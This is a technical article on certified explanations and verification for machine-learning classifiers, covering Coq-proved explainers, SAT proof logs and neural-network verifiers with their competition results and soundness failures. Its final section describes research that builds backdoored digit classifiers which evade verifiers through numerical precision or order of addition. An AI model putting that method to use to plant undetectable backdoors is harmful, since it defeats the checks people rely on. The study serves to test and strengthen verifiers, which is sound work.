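The range of each feature is another assumption, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer takes the ranges from last year's students, none of whom scored below 9 on the quiz. For the student with (10, 10, 5, 0), the algorithm then lowers the quiz mark only to 9. The lower input scores 9.2, still an A, so the algorithm drops the quiz and returns {exam, homework}. A new student with the same exam and homework marks but 0 on the quiz would get a C. The proof remains valid, but only for students within the declared ranges.

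Rounding matters less when the explainer runs the actual classifier instead of reasoning about an idealised version. Rounding can make two numbers equal but never reverses their order, so a weighted sum with positive weights stays monotonic in floating-point arithmetic, provided the program always adds the terms in the same order. A graphics processor that changes the order between runs could give the same input two different scores, which would violate a Coq proof's assumption that a function always gives the same output for the same input.

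The code around the explainer can also display a correct result incorrectly. If the algorithm numbers the features from 1 but the code that prints their names counts from 0, {1, 2} appears as "exam, homework" instead of "quiz, exam".

The last two items on the list are extraction and the OCaml compiler. Extraction optimises code as well as translating it. *Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell*, a chapter from an older Coq manual, describes an automatic routine that inlines constants and simplifies expressions in the OCaml code. Forster and colleagues add that the extraction code has changed since Pierre Letouzey last set out its theory in his doctoral thesis.

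With a verified pipeline published in 2024, after the explainer, users would no longer have to trust the translation from Coq to OCaml. OCaml has no formal specification, so the pipeline's correctness proof relies on Malfunction, which specifies the intermediate language inside the OCaml compiler. Users would still have to trust that this specification matches the real compiler and that the compiler's remaining steps produce correct machine code. The pipeline does not address the other assumptions, such as monotonicity and the declared ranges.

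The pipeline's guarantee may not apply directly to an explainer of this kind, because it covers only plain data exchanged with unverified code, not functions. The natural way to write the algorithm in Coq is as a program that takes the classifier, which is a function, as an argument. A developer could get around this by having the extracted program return each classifier input as a list of numbers and then accept the resulting class as its own next input. Another option is to write the classifier in Coq as well, but that rules out most models that banks already have.

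### Listing every explanation

A single AXp can mislead a user who thinks it is the only one. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) therefore took on the harder task of listing all the explanations of a monotonic classifier's prediction. Marques-Silva and his co-authors had already given a method for this in 2021 that combines their two algorithms with a SAT solver.

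The solver's formula has one true/false variable per feature, marking the feature as free or fixed. The solver returns any combination that the formula allows. The explainer then builds L and U from that combination and predicts the class of each. If the classes agree, the fixed features suffice, and the first algorithm shrinks them to an AXp. If they differ, the second algorithm shrinks the free features to a CXp. The explainer reports the result and adds a clause to the formula so that it doesn't find the same explanation again.

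For the student with (10, 10, 5, 0), the solver might first free only the homework. Both predictions are an A, so the explainer finds {quiz, exam} and adds the clause "free the quiz or the exam". If the solver next frees the quiz and the project, the grades are C and A. The explainer finds the CXp {quiz} and adds "fix the quiz". A third combination leads to the CXp {exam} and the clause "fix the exam". The three clauses cannot all hold, so no combination remains and the list is complete. The method always needs one solver call per explanation and one more to finish.

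Marques-Silva and colleagues state in their prose description of this method that the free features are a subset of an AXp when the two predictions agree. Their own example contradicts this, because the homework is free but the AXp consists of the quiz and the exam. Their pseudocode correctly treats the fixed features as the ones that contain an AXp. A careful reader would easily correct the sentence, but a programmer who worked from it could write a faulty explainer. Coq would not accept a proof that relied on proving a false statement of this kind.

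Every set the explainer reports is a genuine AXp or CXp, whatever the solver proposes, because the explainer checks each proposal with two predictions and then runs an algorithm that has its own proof. A proposal that violates the formula can at worst make the explainer repeat a result. The dangerous error occurs when the solver reports too early that nothing remains, because the user then gets an incomplete list that looks complete. To rule this out, a developer can prove the solver correct or have it write a proof log for the final answer.

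Slow code can matter much more here, because the list of explanations may be enormous. For example, if a monotonic classifier approves applicants who meet more than half of 20 yes/no criteria, an applicant who meets all 20 has 352,716 explanations, because any 11 criteria form an AXp and any 10 form a CXp. With 40 criteria, there are more than 10¹¹ AXps alone, and even fast code would not make listing them all practical. Marques-Silva and his co-authors also proved that even deciding whether a prediction's AXps outnumber about half the classifier's features is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

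Speed matters between these extremes. Each explanation adds a clause to the formula, so the solver's work tends to grow while the time per prediction stays the same. MonoXP's solver took a tiny share of the running time when there were nine explanations per prediction, but that share can't be assumed for a list of 100,000. On a list that long, a solver that was 100 times slower because it was written to be proved correct could take up most of the running time. This won't matter to the many users who don't need the full list. They can stop after the first few explanations, which are correct even if the list is incomplete.

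### Random forests

Without monotonicity, the predictions at L and U no longer determine the predictions between them. For random forests, *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* proves that computing even one AXp is Dᴾ-hard, that is, at least as hard as deciding, for a pair of formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. The explainer therefore again needs a logical formula and a solver. A Coq proof then has to cover the voting rule and the translation into the formula, where PyXAI's tie-break bug arose, and the developer must also decide how to handle the solver.

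The GitHub project *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, by the developer rozlynd, aims to define an explanation algorithm in Coq, prove it correct for abductive and contrastive explanations, and extract it to OCaml. So far, the extracted program only makes a forest's predictions and doesn't explain them.

The program uses OCaml's floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions. This is sensible for a forest in which each tree has one vote, because the trees only compare feature values with thresholds, and comparisons involve no rounding. It would be riskier for boosted trees, which add up many decimal scores. Using floating-point numbers also means that anyone who compiles the program has to link it with part of Coq's kernel library.

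Hurault's group is also working on forests. She leads ForML, a French research project that, according to its web page, *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*, will develop explanation programs that are either proved correct or produce a certificate to justify each answer. Defourné has given ForML talks on translating random-forest explanations into SAT. The algorithms for monotonic classifiers appeared in 2021, the Coq proof of the basic ones in 2023 and the work on certified enumeration in 2025, which suggests that each extension of scope takes considerable labour.

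Some widely used models are easier to explain than forests. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which a program can find one explanation in polynomial time. Both are natural candidates for an explainer proved correct in Coq, and so are tree ensembles that a learning method has forced to be monotonic, like the one in the diabetes experiment.

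A bank could also replace the forest with a model that is easier to explain. In *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*, Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026) look for models in which a few features are always enough to explain a decision. A k-DNF is a list of conditions, each combining at most k yes/no facts, and its output is "yes" if any condition holds. If both the "yes" and the "no" decisions can be written as k-DNFs, every decision has an explanation with at most k features.

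The loan rule from the first section qualifies with k = 2, because no decision needs more than two features to explain it. The bank approves an applicant who has an income and a home, or an income and a guarantor. It rejects one who has no income, or who has neither a home nor a guarantor.

Bousdira and her co-authors search for such models with software built on a formally verified SAT encoding, so the proof covers the translation into logic. The models they found, a subfamily called nested DNFs, were as accurate as random forests in their experiments. If that holds on a bank's own data, the bank could have short explanations without waiting for a verified forest explainer, but it would have to replace its current model.

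## Proof logs for the SAT solvers inside explainers

To explain one prediction of a random forest, an explainer calls a SAT solver about once for each of the model's features, and one wrong answer can spoil the explanation. Developers could prove the solver itself correct, but they would lose much of its speed. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, observe that solvers extracted from a proof assistant can't match the speed of hand-optimised ones, which rely on low-level code that is extremely hard to verify. They left the fast solver unverified, had it log its reasoning, and proved only the log-checking program correct.

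### The certificate for an abductive explanation

An abductive explanation (AXp) is correct if its features suffice for the prediction and none is superfluous, and these two conditions need different kinds of evidence.

For sufficiency, no input may agree with v on X and get another class. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* expresses this as the requirement that the formula

[⋀ᵢ∈X (xᵢ = vᵢ)] ∧ Enc(κ(x) ≠ κ(v))

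be unsatisfiable, where Enc is the translation of the forest and of a changed prediction into logic. One proof of unsatisfiability covers all inputs at once.

Proving that X is minimal requires, for each feature i in X, one input that agrees with v on the rest of X but gets a different class. Since a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, these inputs also rule out every smaller subset of X. An AXp with k features therefore needs one proof and k inputs, while a contrastive explanation (CXp) with k features needs k proofs and one input with a different class.

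The explainer's usual loop already produces every part of this certificate. Whenever the solver answers "satisfiable", the feature has to stay, and the solver returns an input that shows why. After the last "unsatisfiable" answer lets the explainer drop a feature, the remaining set is the final X, so the log of that answer proves that X is sufficient. Mistakes in earlier answers don't matter if the certificate passes. On a dataset with 64 features and ten classes, the explainer in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* got an average of 35 "satisfiable" and 29 "unsatisfiable" answers per explanation, so each certificate would need about 35 inputs and one proof instead of 29.

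That explainer keeps one solver running for all its queries, so the last proof may use clauses learned during earlier ones. The developer would therefore have to log the whole session or run the last query on a fresh solver.

The same paper has an example small enough to certify by hand. A forest of three trees predicts heart disease for a patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70. The AXp is {blocked arteries, chest pain}. Trees 1 and 2 would vote "no" if the patient had no blocked arteries, and all three would vote "no" if the patient had no chest pain. Running the forest on those two altered patients confirms that neither feature is superfluous.

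### A resolution proof

Sufficiency takes an argument about all patients. Let B stand for blocked arteries, C for chest pain, G for good circulation, and N₁ and N₃ for "no" votes from trees 1 and 3. A patient who has both B and C but whom the forest predicts to be healthy would have to satisfy these six clauses:

1. B
2. C
3. ¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬N₁ (tree 1 votes "yes" given B and C)
4. ¬B ∨ ¬G ∨ ¬N₃ (tree 3 votes "yes" given B and G)
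5. ¬C ∨ G ∨ ¬N₃ (tree 3 votes "yes" given C and no G)
6. N₁ ∨ N₃ (two of the three trees must vote "no", so tree 1 or tree 3 must)

A resolution proof uses a single rule. If one clause contains p and another contains ¬p, at least one of their remaining literals must be true, so those literals form a new clause that follows from the first two.

| Step | New clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | ¬G ∨ ¬N₃ | 1 and 4 |
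| 8 | G ∨ ¬N₃ | 2 and 5 |
| 9 | ¬N₃ | 7 and 8 |
| 10 | N₁ | 6 and 9 |
| 11 | ¬C ∨ ¬N₁ | 1 and 3 |
| 12 | ¬N₁ | 2 and 11 |
| 13 | the empty clause | 10 and 12 |

An empty clause cannot be true, so no such patient exists. Tree 2 and the patient's weight do not appear in the proof because neither can change the outcome.

A checker only has to compare two earlier clauses at each step. The solver has to find those steps, which requires guessing, backtracking and elaborate bookkeeping on a formula with tens of thousands of clauses. The checker can do its job even if the solver's search contains errors. However, proofs can be very long, and most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof at all.

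### The resolution checker proved in Coq

Many solvers don't log individual resolution steps. In the common DRAT format, a solver lists the clauses it has learned, and the checker must search for the earlier clauses that justify each one. Fast search uses pointer structures that are awkward to reproduce in a proof assistant. Cruz-Filipe and his co-authors therefore designed the GRIT format, which lists the justifying clauses in the order the checker uses them.

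One GRIT line can replace several resolution steps. To check ¬N₃ in the example, the checker assumes N₃ and goes through clauses 1, 2, 4 and 5. Clauses 1 and 2 give B and C, clause 4 then rules out G, and clause 5 cannot hold. A second line derives the empty clause in the same way from ¬N₃ and clauses 6, 1, 2 and 3. GRIT also marks clauses that the proof no longer needs. Deleting them made the Coq-proved checker more than ten times faster on the larger formulas.

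The whole algorithm fits in 25 lines of Python. The authors proved in Coq that if their version accepts a log for a formula, the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem holds for every possible log, so users need not trust the solver or the unverified, modified version of the checker drat-trim that converts the solver's output to the GRIT format.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extracted the checker to OCaml and ran it on 280 unsatisfiable formulas from the 2015 and 2016 SAT competitions, with a limit of 20,000 seconds per formula. It checked 260 and timed out on the other 20 because of the proved set data structure, which stores sets as search trees. Each node in its Coq definition holds an element and two subtrees but no record of balance, so the trees can probably degenerate into long branches. The team then extracted a second version that used OCaml's own sets instead of the proved ones.

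| | Sets proved in Coq | OCaml's own sets |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas checked | 260 of 280 | 280 of 280 |
| Time for checking | 412,470 s | 186,599 s |
| Time for conversion to GRIT | 241,454 s | 281,516 s |
| Overhead over drat-trim, conversion included | 180% | 75% |

The times in the left-hand column leave out the 20 failures, so the real gap is wider. The 75% is also partly due to the comparison with drat-trim, which has to do the search that GRIT avoids. The paper's unproved GRIT checker, written in C, got through all 280 files in 844 seconds, over 200 times faster than even the version with OCaml's sets. But conversion takes so long that the whole process would have needed about 282,000 seconds with the C checker, compared with 468,000 with the proved one, which is 66% more.

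Both versions already had more in their trusted base than Coq's kernel, the extraction step and the OCaml compiler. To name variables and clauses, the authors had replaced Coq's binary numbers with machine integers and added a short unproved function to compare them. They had also mapped the type that holds the log to OCaml's lazy lists, so the program reads the log as it goes instead of loading it all into memory. They acknowledge that such a mapping could in principle break the guarantee but argue that this one doesn't.

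The exchange added OCaml's implementation of sets to the code that must be trusted. The checker decides every step by subtracting from a clause the literals it has already ruled out, and if nothing is left, it has found a contradiction. If a bug made it subtract one literal too many, it could accept a false proof. The Coq theorem would not apply, because it is about the other data structure. The risk is probably small because OCaml's sets have many users, but no proof rules it out. Proving a faster tree correct in Coq would have avoided the added trust, but it would have taken more work.

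The researchers kept the proved sets for their largest test, which checked a computer proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples conjecture. The conjecture says that however the positive integers are coloured with two colours, some a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Solving the million subproblems took 508 processor days, conversion took 871 and checking took 2,608. The researchers add that their result depends on the problem having been translated correctly into logic.

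### Checkers proved down to machine code

The LRAT format keeps GRIT's ordered hints and also covers reasoning steps beyond resolution. The 2026 paper *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* reports that checking LRAT logs has become faster than solving the formulas with the solver CaDiCaL.

The LRAT checker cake_lpr has a smaller trusted base than the Coq checker. Its developers compiled it with CakeML, which is itself proved correct, so the guarantee extends to the machine code and users don't have to trust an extraction step or an ordinary compiler. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built an LRAT checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. It ran about eight times faster than cake_lpr on the 29 logs that both checked, and as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one thread, but its users still have to trust the Rust compiler. All the timings come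 from one busy laptop, and the paper describes them as indicative.

A different kind of log works better for forests. A majority vote is a sum, which a SAT solver can handle only after the explainer has encoded it as many clauses. VeriPB, a proof system for 0–1 linear inequalities, can state in one line that at least two of three trees must vote "no". *Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB* (McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system checks a log in two steps. First, a convenient but unverified checker searches for missing details, fills them in, and writes a simpler log. Then CakePB, which is formally verified down to x64 or ARMv8 machine code, checks the simpler log. If CakePB runs out of memory, it stops without declaring anything proved.

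### What logging would cost an explainer

Explainers for tree ensembles also use MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many clauses as possible instead of all of them. Marques-Silva credits these solvers with making it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) measures how much adding VeriPB logs slows one of them. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long, and the solver failed on six of the 701 problems it could solve without logging. Checking the logs took a median of 42.94 times as long as solving, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use.

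A checker that slow would be less of a problem for an explainer than for most programs. In the example with 64 features, an explanation took 2.78 seconds on average. If the one answer that needs a proof took a typical share of that time, and checking took 43 times as long as solving, the check would take about two seconds. If the log had to cover the whole session, checking might take two minutes. That is tolerable for a single decision, but large batches would need a checker closer to LRAT speeds.

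No explainer for machine-learning models appears to produce proof logs yet, although the neural-network verifier Marabou can. In 2024, *Logic-Based Explainability* described certified explanations as limited to monotonic classifiers and left other models to future research. ForML, a French project that plans to produce certificates for individual answers, is the most likely to change this.

### The translation into logic

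Even a perfect checker does not prove that the model was translated correctly into a formula. For example, PyXAI's faulty formula left out ties, so CakePB could have accepted a correct log for a wrong explanation.

Anyone can run the certificate's inputs through the real forest, which gives some protection against translation errors. This check catches a translation that admits impossible inputs, such as a flower with two petal lengths, because nobody can build such an input. But it doesn't catch a translation that leaves out real inputs, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes an insufficient set of features look sufficient.

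The details are easy to get wrong. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* handles ties by setting the threshold for another class to beat the predicted one at either M or M + 1, where M is the number of trees, depending on which class comes first in the ordering. The authors also had to modify scikit-learn so that its forests counted votes instead of combining probability estimates, because their formula would not fit a forest from the unmodified library.

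Developers can close this gap by also proving the translation correct. McCreesh and his co-authors did this for the problem of finding all maximal cliques in a graph, which are groups of mutually connected points that no further point can join. They proved that the solutions of their inequalities correspond to the graph's maximal cliques, and combined that proof with CakePB's. A similar front end for forests looks feasible, since a tree is a list of rules and the vote is one inequality.

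*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a tool that turns a solver's log into a Lean theorem. The formula can come from a translation written in Lean, so a developer who also defined the forest in Lean could prove the translation faithful and obtain a theorem about the forest itself. On a 276 MB log, the tool needed about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

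### Logs for lists and counts

According to McCreesh and colleagues, until recently no proof-logging system could efficiently show that a list of solutions was complete. Solvers take shortcuts that are harmless when they only need to determine whether a solution exists. Given X + Y = 1, for instance, a solver may consider only the cases with X ≤ Y, since swapping the two values gives the others, but this leaves half the solutions off the list. Solvers also delete constraints to save memory, which can admit false solutions.

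The 2026 version of VeriPB lets the user name the variables that matter. A shortcut must not change their values, and the checker allows deletion of an essential constraint only if the remaining ones still justify it. Each time the solver logs a solution, the checker tests it and adds a constraint that forbids repeating it. Once the log derives a contradiction, the list of solutions is complete. CakePB includes a proof that this argument is correct, and it has verified tens of thousands of lists from a constraint solver's test suite.

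For an explainer that lists every AXp and CXp, an ordinary log of the solver's final answer is enough if each listed explanation has its own certificate. The new logs would be more useful for probabilistic explanations. To show that a set of features fixes the prediction for 95% of inputs, a program has to count inputs, and missing one changes the percentage. McCreesh and his co-authors also sketch how VeriPB could certify counts without listing every solution.

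### Turning a proof into an explanation

A proof log can also supply the explanation itself. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) deals with constraint problems such as timetables and Sudokus, not machine-learning models. When such a problem has no solution, it aims to show the user why in a sequence of simple steps, each of which derives a fact about individual variables from a few of the user's own constraints. Earlier methods built the sequence one step at a time, and each step took many slow solver calls.

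Bleukx and his co-authors start from the solver's proof. They remove steps about auxiliary variables, which the software introduced and the user has never seen, and replace the solver's internal constraints with the user's constraints they came from. They then discard steps that contribute nothing, remove steps that relate several variables, and merge steps that have the same justification. They can also search for the smallest set of constraints that justifies each remaining step, either among those the proof used or among all available constraints.

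They tested this on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 scheduling problems with too little time, and 102 example models to which they had added errors. Without the optional search, the method was about 100 times faster than the previous best on the Sudokus and schedules. The slowest variant was still at least ten times faster. On the faulty models, the older method ran out of time or memory in 29 cases.

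| Average number of steps / constraints in the hardest step | Sudoku | Scheduling | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof without the optional search | 85.9 / 7.5 | 24.3 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 3.5 |
| Proof with a final search among all constraints | 62.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.0 |
| Previous best method | 37.2 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 7.3 / 1.4 |

For scheduling problems, the search makes the explanations about as simple as the older method's. For Sudokus, they remain longer than the older method's, and the hardest step uses more constraints on average, though Bleukx and colleagues attribute this mainly to outliers. The proof reflects the steps the solver took, and some facts outside those steps are easier to explain.

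To apply this to a forest, someone would have to decide which variables the user understands. In the heart-disease proof, every step before the last mentions a tree's vote. If votes count as auxiliary, the method removes those steps and leaves one that cites all the constraints together, which explains nothing. If the doctor is willing to think about individual trees, the proof shrinks to a short argument: with blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 3 cannot vote "no", so tree 1 would have to vote "no", but it can't either.

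## Fast neural-network verifiers and rounding errors

Before an explainer for a neural network drops a pixel from an explanation, it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same under every small change to that pixel and the pixels it has already dropped. A 28-by-28 image requires 784 of these checks, so the explainer is only practical if the verifier is fast.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the most successful of the fast verifiers. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and its guarantees come from theorems about its method, not from a proof of its code. If it runs out of time while checking whether a pixel can be dropped from an explanation, the explainer can safely keep the pixel, which at worst makes the explanation longer than necessary. But if it wrongly reports that the pixel can be dropped, the explainer removes a pixel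 that the prediction depends on.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

α,β-CROWN combines two techniques. Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output from limits on its input, and branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show both. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), m = 2.5 − a − b.

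The output m is the predicted class's lead over its only rival. At the input (0, 0), m is 2.5. The verifier has to show that m stays positive for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The minimum of m over this range is 0.5, but the verifier can't establish this by testing every input, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest kind of bound propagation uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and m is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything. The intervals allow a and b to equal 2 at the same time, although a reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and b only at (1, −1).

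CROWN, the oldest part of the tool, uses straight lines instead. Between −2 and 2, the bent graph of max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Therefore

a + b ≤ [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] + [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

and m is at least −0.5. The bound has improved because x₂ cancels out. In larger networks, some bounds need a line *below* the graph, where any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. The α in the tool's name refers to a step that adjusts such slopes to tighten the final bound.

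Since −0.5 is still negative, the verifier splits the problem by whether a neuron is *on* or *off*. A neuron is on if its sum is at least zero, and outputs that sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. In each case, the graph of its output is a straight line with no bend.

| Case | What the verifier can use | Bound on m | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a off | a = 0 and b ≤ 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| a on | a = x₁ + x₂ and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | −0.5 | Split on b |
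| a on, b off | a ≤ 2 and b = 0 | 0.5 | Proved |
| a on, b on | a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so the prediction is certified robust. The β in the name refers to a method for using the condition that defines a case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, when computing the bounds. It doesn't help in this small example, but it often does in larger ones.

A network with n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases that the verifier may have to bound. Each case needs the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, so the verifier can stack many cases into one large array and bound them in a single pass on a GPU. A conventional solver for linear inequalities would take a different sequence of steps for each case, which suits a GPU much less well.

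### VNN-COMP 2026

In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. There was no bonus for finishing early.

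The people who proposed each set of problems also chose its time limits. These limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16, an image network with 138 million parameters. One set, which includes 28-by-28 images, allowed 30 seconds on average. At that limit, an explainer's 784 queries, one per pixel, could take six and a half hours.

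| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN won with 94% of the problems solved, including all 18 for VGGNet16. The top eight tools all ran on the machines with GPUs. This doesn't measure what the GPU contributes, since the tools also use different algorithms. Branch-and-bound appears to contribute a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN but never splits a problem, and it proved only 544 properties. It also ran without a GPU, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

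The winner, α,β-CROWN, is still too slow for some queries. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran it on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers trained for certified robustness. It exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per query on 2,994 of them.

The organisers recorded 1,135 penalties across eight of the tools. Agate's developer attributes at least some of its 955 penalties to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so readers can't tell from it how many penalties were for false proofs.

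It also misses false proofs that no tool refuted. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has to produce it, and if no tool can, "holds" counts as correct. SobolBox, which only samples inputs, received credit for 204 "holds" answers, although its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". On 200 problems about vision transformers, a modern type of image network, the tool ACT reported that every property holds, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be right, but its score shows only that no competitor produced a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou also reported 100% on vision transformers, and its answers later turned out to be unsound.

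Vibecheck came second with no penalties. Its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it in two months. Code that nobody has proved correct can evidently do very well on these tests, whether a person or an AI writes it.

### Hidden counterexamples

α,β-CROWN received its one penalty on SoundnessBench, a set of problems that its own team proposes for catching unsound verifiers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe how they built the original version. They trained small networks to misclassify certain inputs that they had chosen in advance. A verifier that reports such a network robust around the original input must be wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample.

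The counterexamples had to be hard to find, because most verifiers first run a quick search for an input that changes the class, and finding one would end the test before the proof procedure started. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network towards two conflicting goals, which were to misclassify the chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to classify everything around them correctly. They then ran much stronger searches on the trained networks and discarded every counterexample they found, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

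They tested four verifiers in seven versions or settings.

| Verifier | False "holds" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on how it splits | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on how it splits | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh neurons and two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None (does not support vision transformers) |
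| PyRAT | 0 | None (does not support vision transformers) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a coding mistake in auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use, and not from rounding. The mistake affected average pooling, in which a layer slides a window across the image and averages the pixels inside it. The code treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, and when it didn't, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the mistake. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from the connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

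Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling mistake, because both tools used the faulty library. Formally verifying the bounding code could have exposed it, if the specification defined pooling correctly.

Every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A tool could therefore avoid penalties by never reporting that a property holds. The 2026 version also includes properties that several verifiers report as true. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 problems and got one wrong, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

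### Two sources of rounding error

Even a verifier without coding mistakes can give wrong answers because of rounding, which can enter in two places. One is the verifier's own calculation. The theorem behind bound propagation is about real numbers, but α,β-CROWN computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. If the true bound on m is −10⁻⁹ and rounding turns it into 10⁻⁹, the verifier wrongly reports a proof. Branch-and-bound is vulnerable to such errors because it stops splitting a case as soon as the bound is positive, however slightly.

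Researchers have known for years that rounding errors can make verifiers unsound. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that proved two verifiers unsound. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solvers that some verifiers use.

The other place is the deployed network, which also computes in floating point. A verifier could do all its arithmetic exactly and still be wrong about the network that the bank runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, make this distinction precise. Let f(x) be the predicted class's lead in real arithmetic, and let r(x, E) be the set of all values that a deployment environment E could compute for it. The environment includes the hardware, the software, the precision and the order of operations. A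 verifier is *theoretically sound* if, whenever it reports that a property holds,

f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the region.

It is *practically sound* if, in that case,

z ≥ 0 for every input x in the region and every z in r(x, E).

The competition's organisers have also had to deal with this difference. Before 2026, they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could contradict each other and both be right. Since then, a counterexample has had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers check it by running it on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it gets full points, but a tool that reported "holds" loses no points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not independent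 of the software.

### Networks that depend on the order of addition

A common defence against rounding is to round outwards: the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. Szász and his co-authors prove that this guarantees theoretical soundness but not practical soundness. One of their examples is the sum

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³,

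with 512 ones. From left to right, a computer using 64-bit numbers gets exactly 512. A verifier that adds in this order never has to round anything, so its interval runs from 512 to 512. But a machine that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away every 1 it adds and ends up with 0. Outward rounding would cover both results if the verifier also started with 2⁵³, since its interval would then run from 0 to 1,024.

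The researchers used sums like this to build backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoored networks are 98.11% accurate in normal use, but accuracy falls to 0.11% when a particular precision or order of addition activates the backdoor, whatever the input. The researchers ran three networks with order-dependent backdoors in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then gave these networks and one with a precision-dependent backdoor to eight verifiers, some in several configurations, with 100 test images each.

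| What activates the backdoor | Environments that activated it | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Every one with that precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Batch size alone could change a network's accuracy. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network in the second row was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. The verifiers that failed on the other networks include β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those tools happened to compute wider intervals or add numbers in a different order.

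None of the environments activated the hardest backdoor, so a critic could say that the verifiers were right about every deployment tested. The researchers reply that a verifier should cover every order of operations that a complex system might use, because those orders are hard to list.

These results are most worrying for someone who buys a network from a stranger, since the attacker has to choose the weights. A bank that trains its own network would care more about how often rounding causes failures when nobody has tampered with the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for such failures in a simpler kind of certifier, which computes in exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained networks, he found no image within the standard distance that contradicted a test image's certificate. He did find some after manipulating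 the weights.

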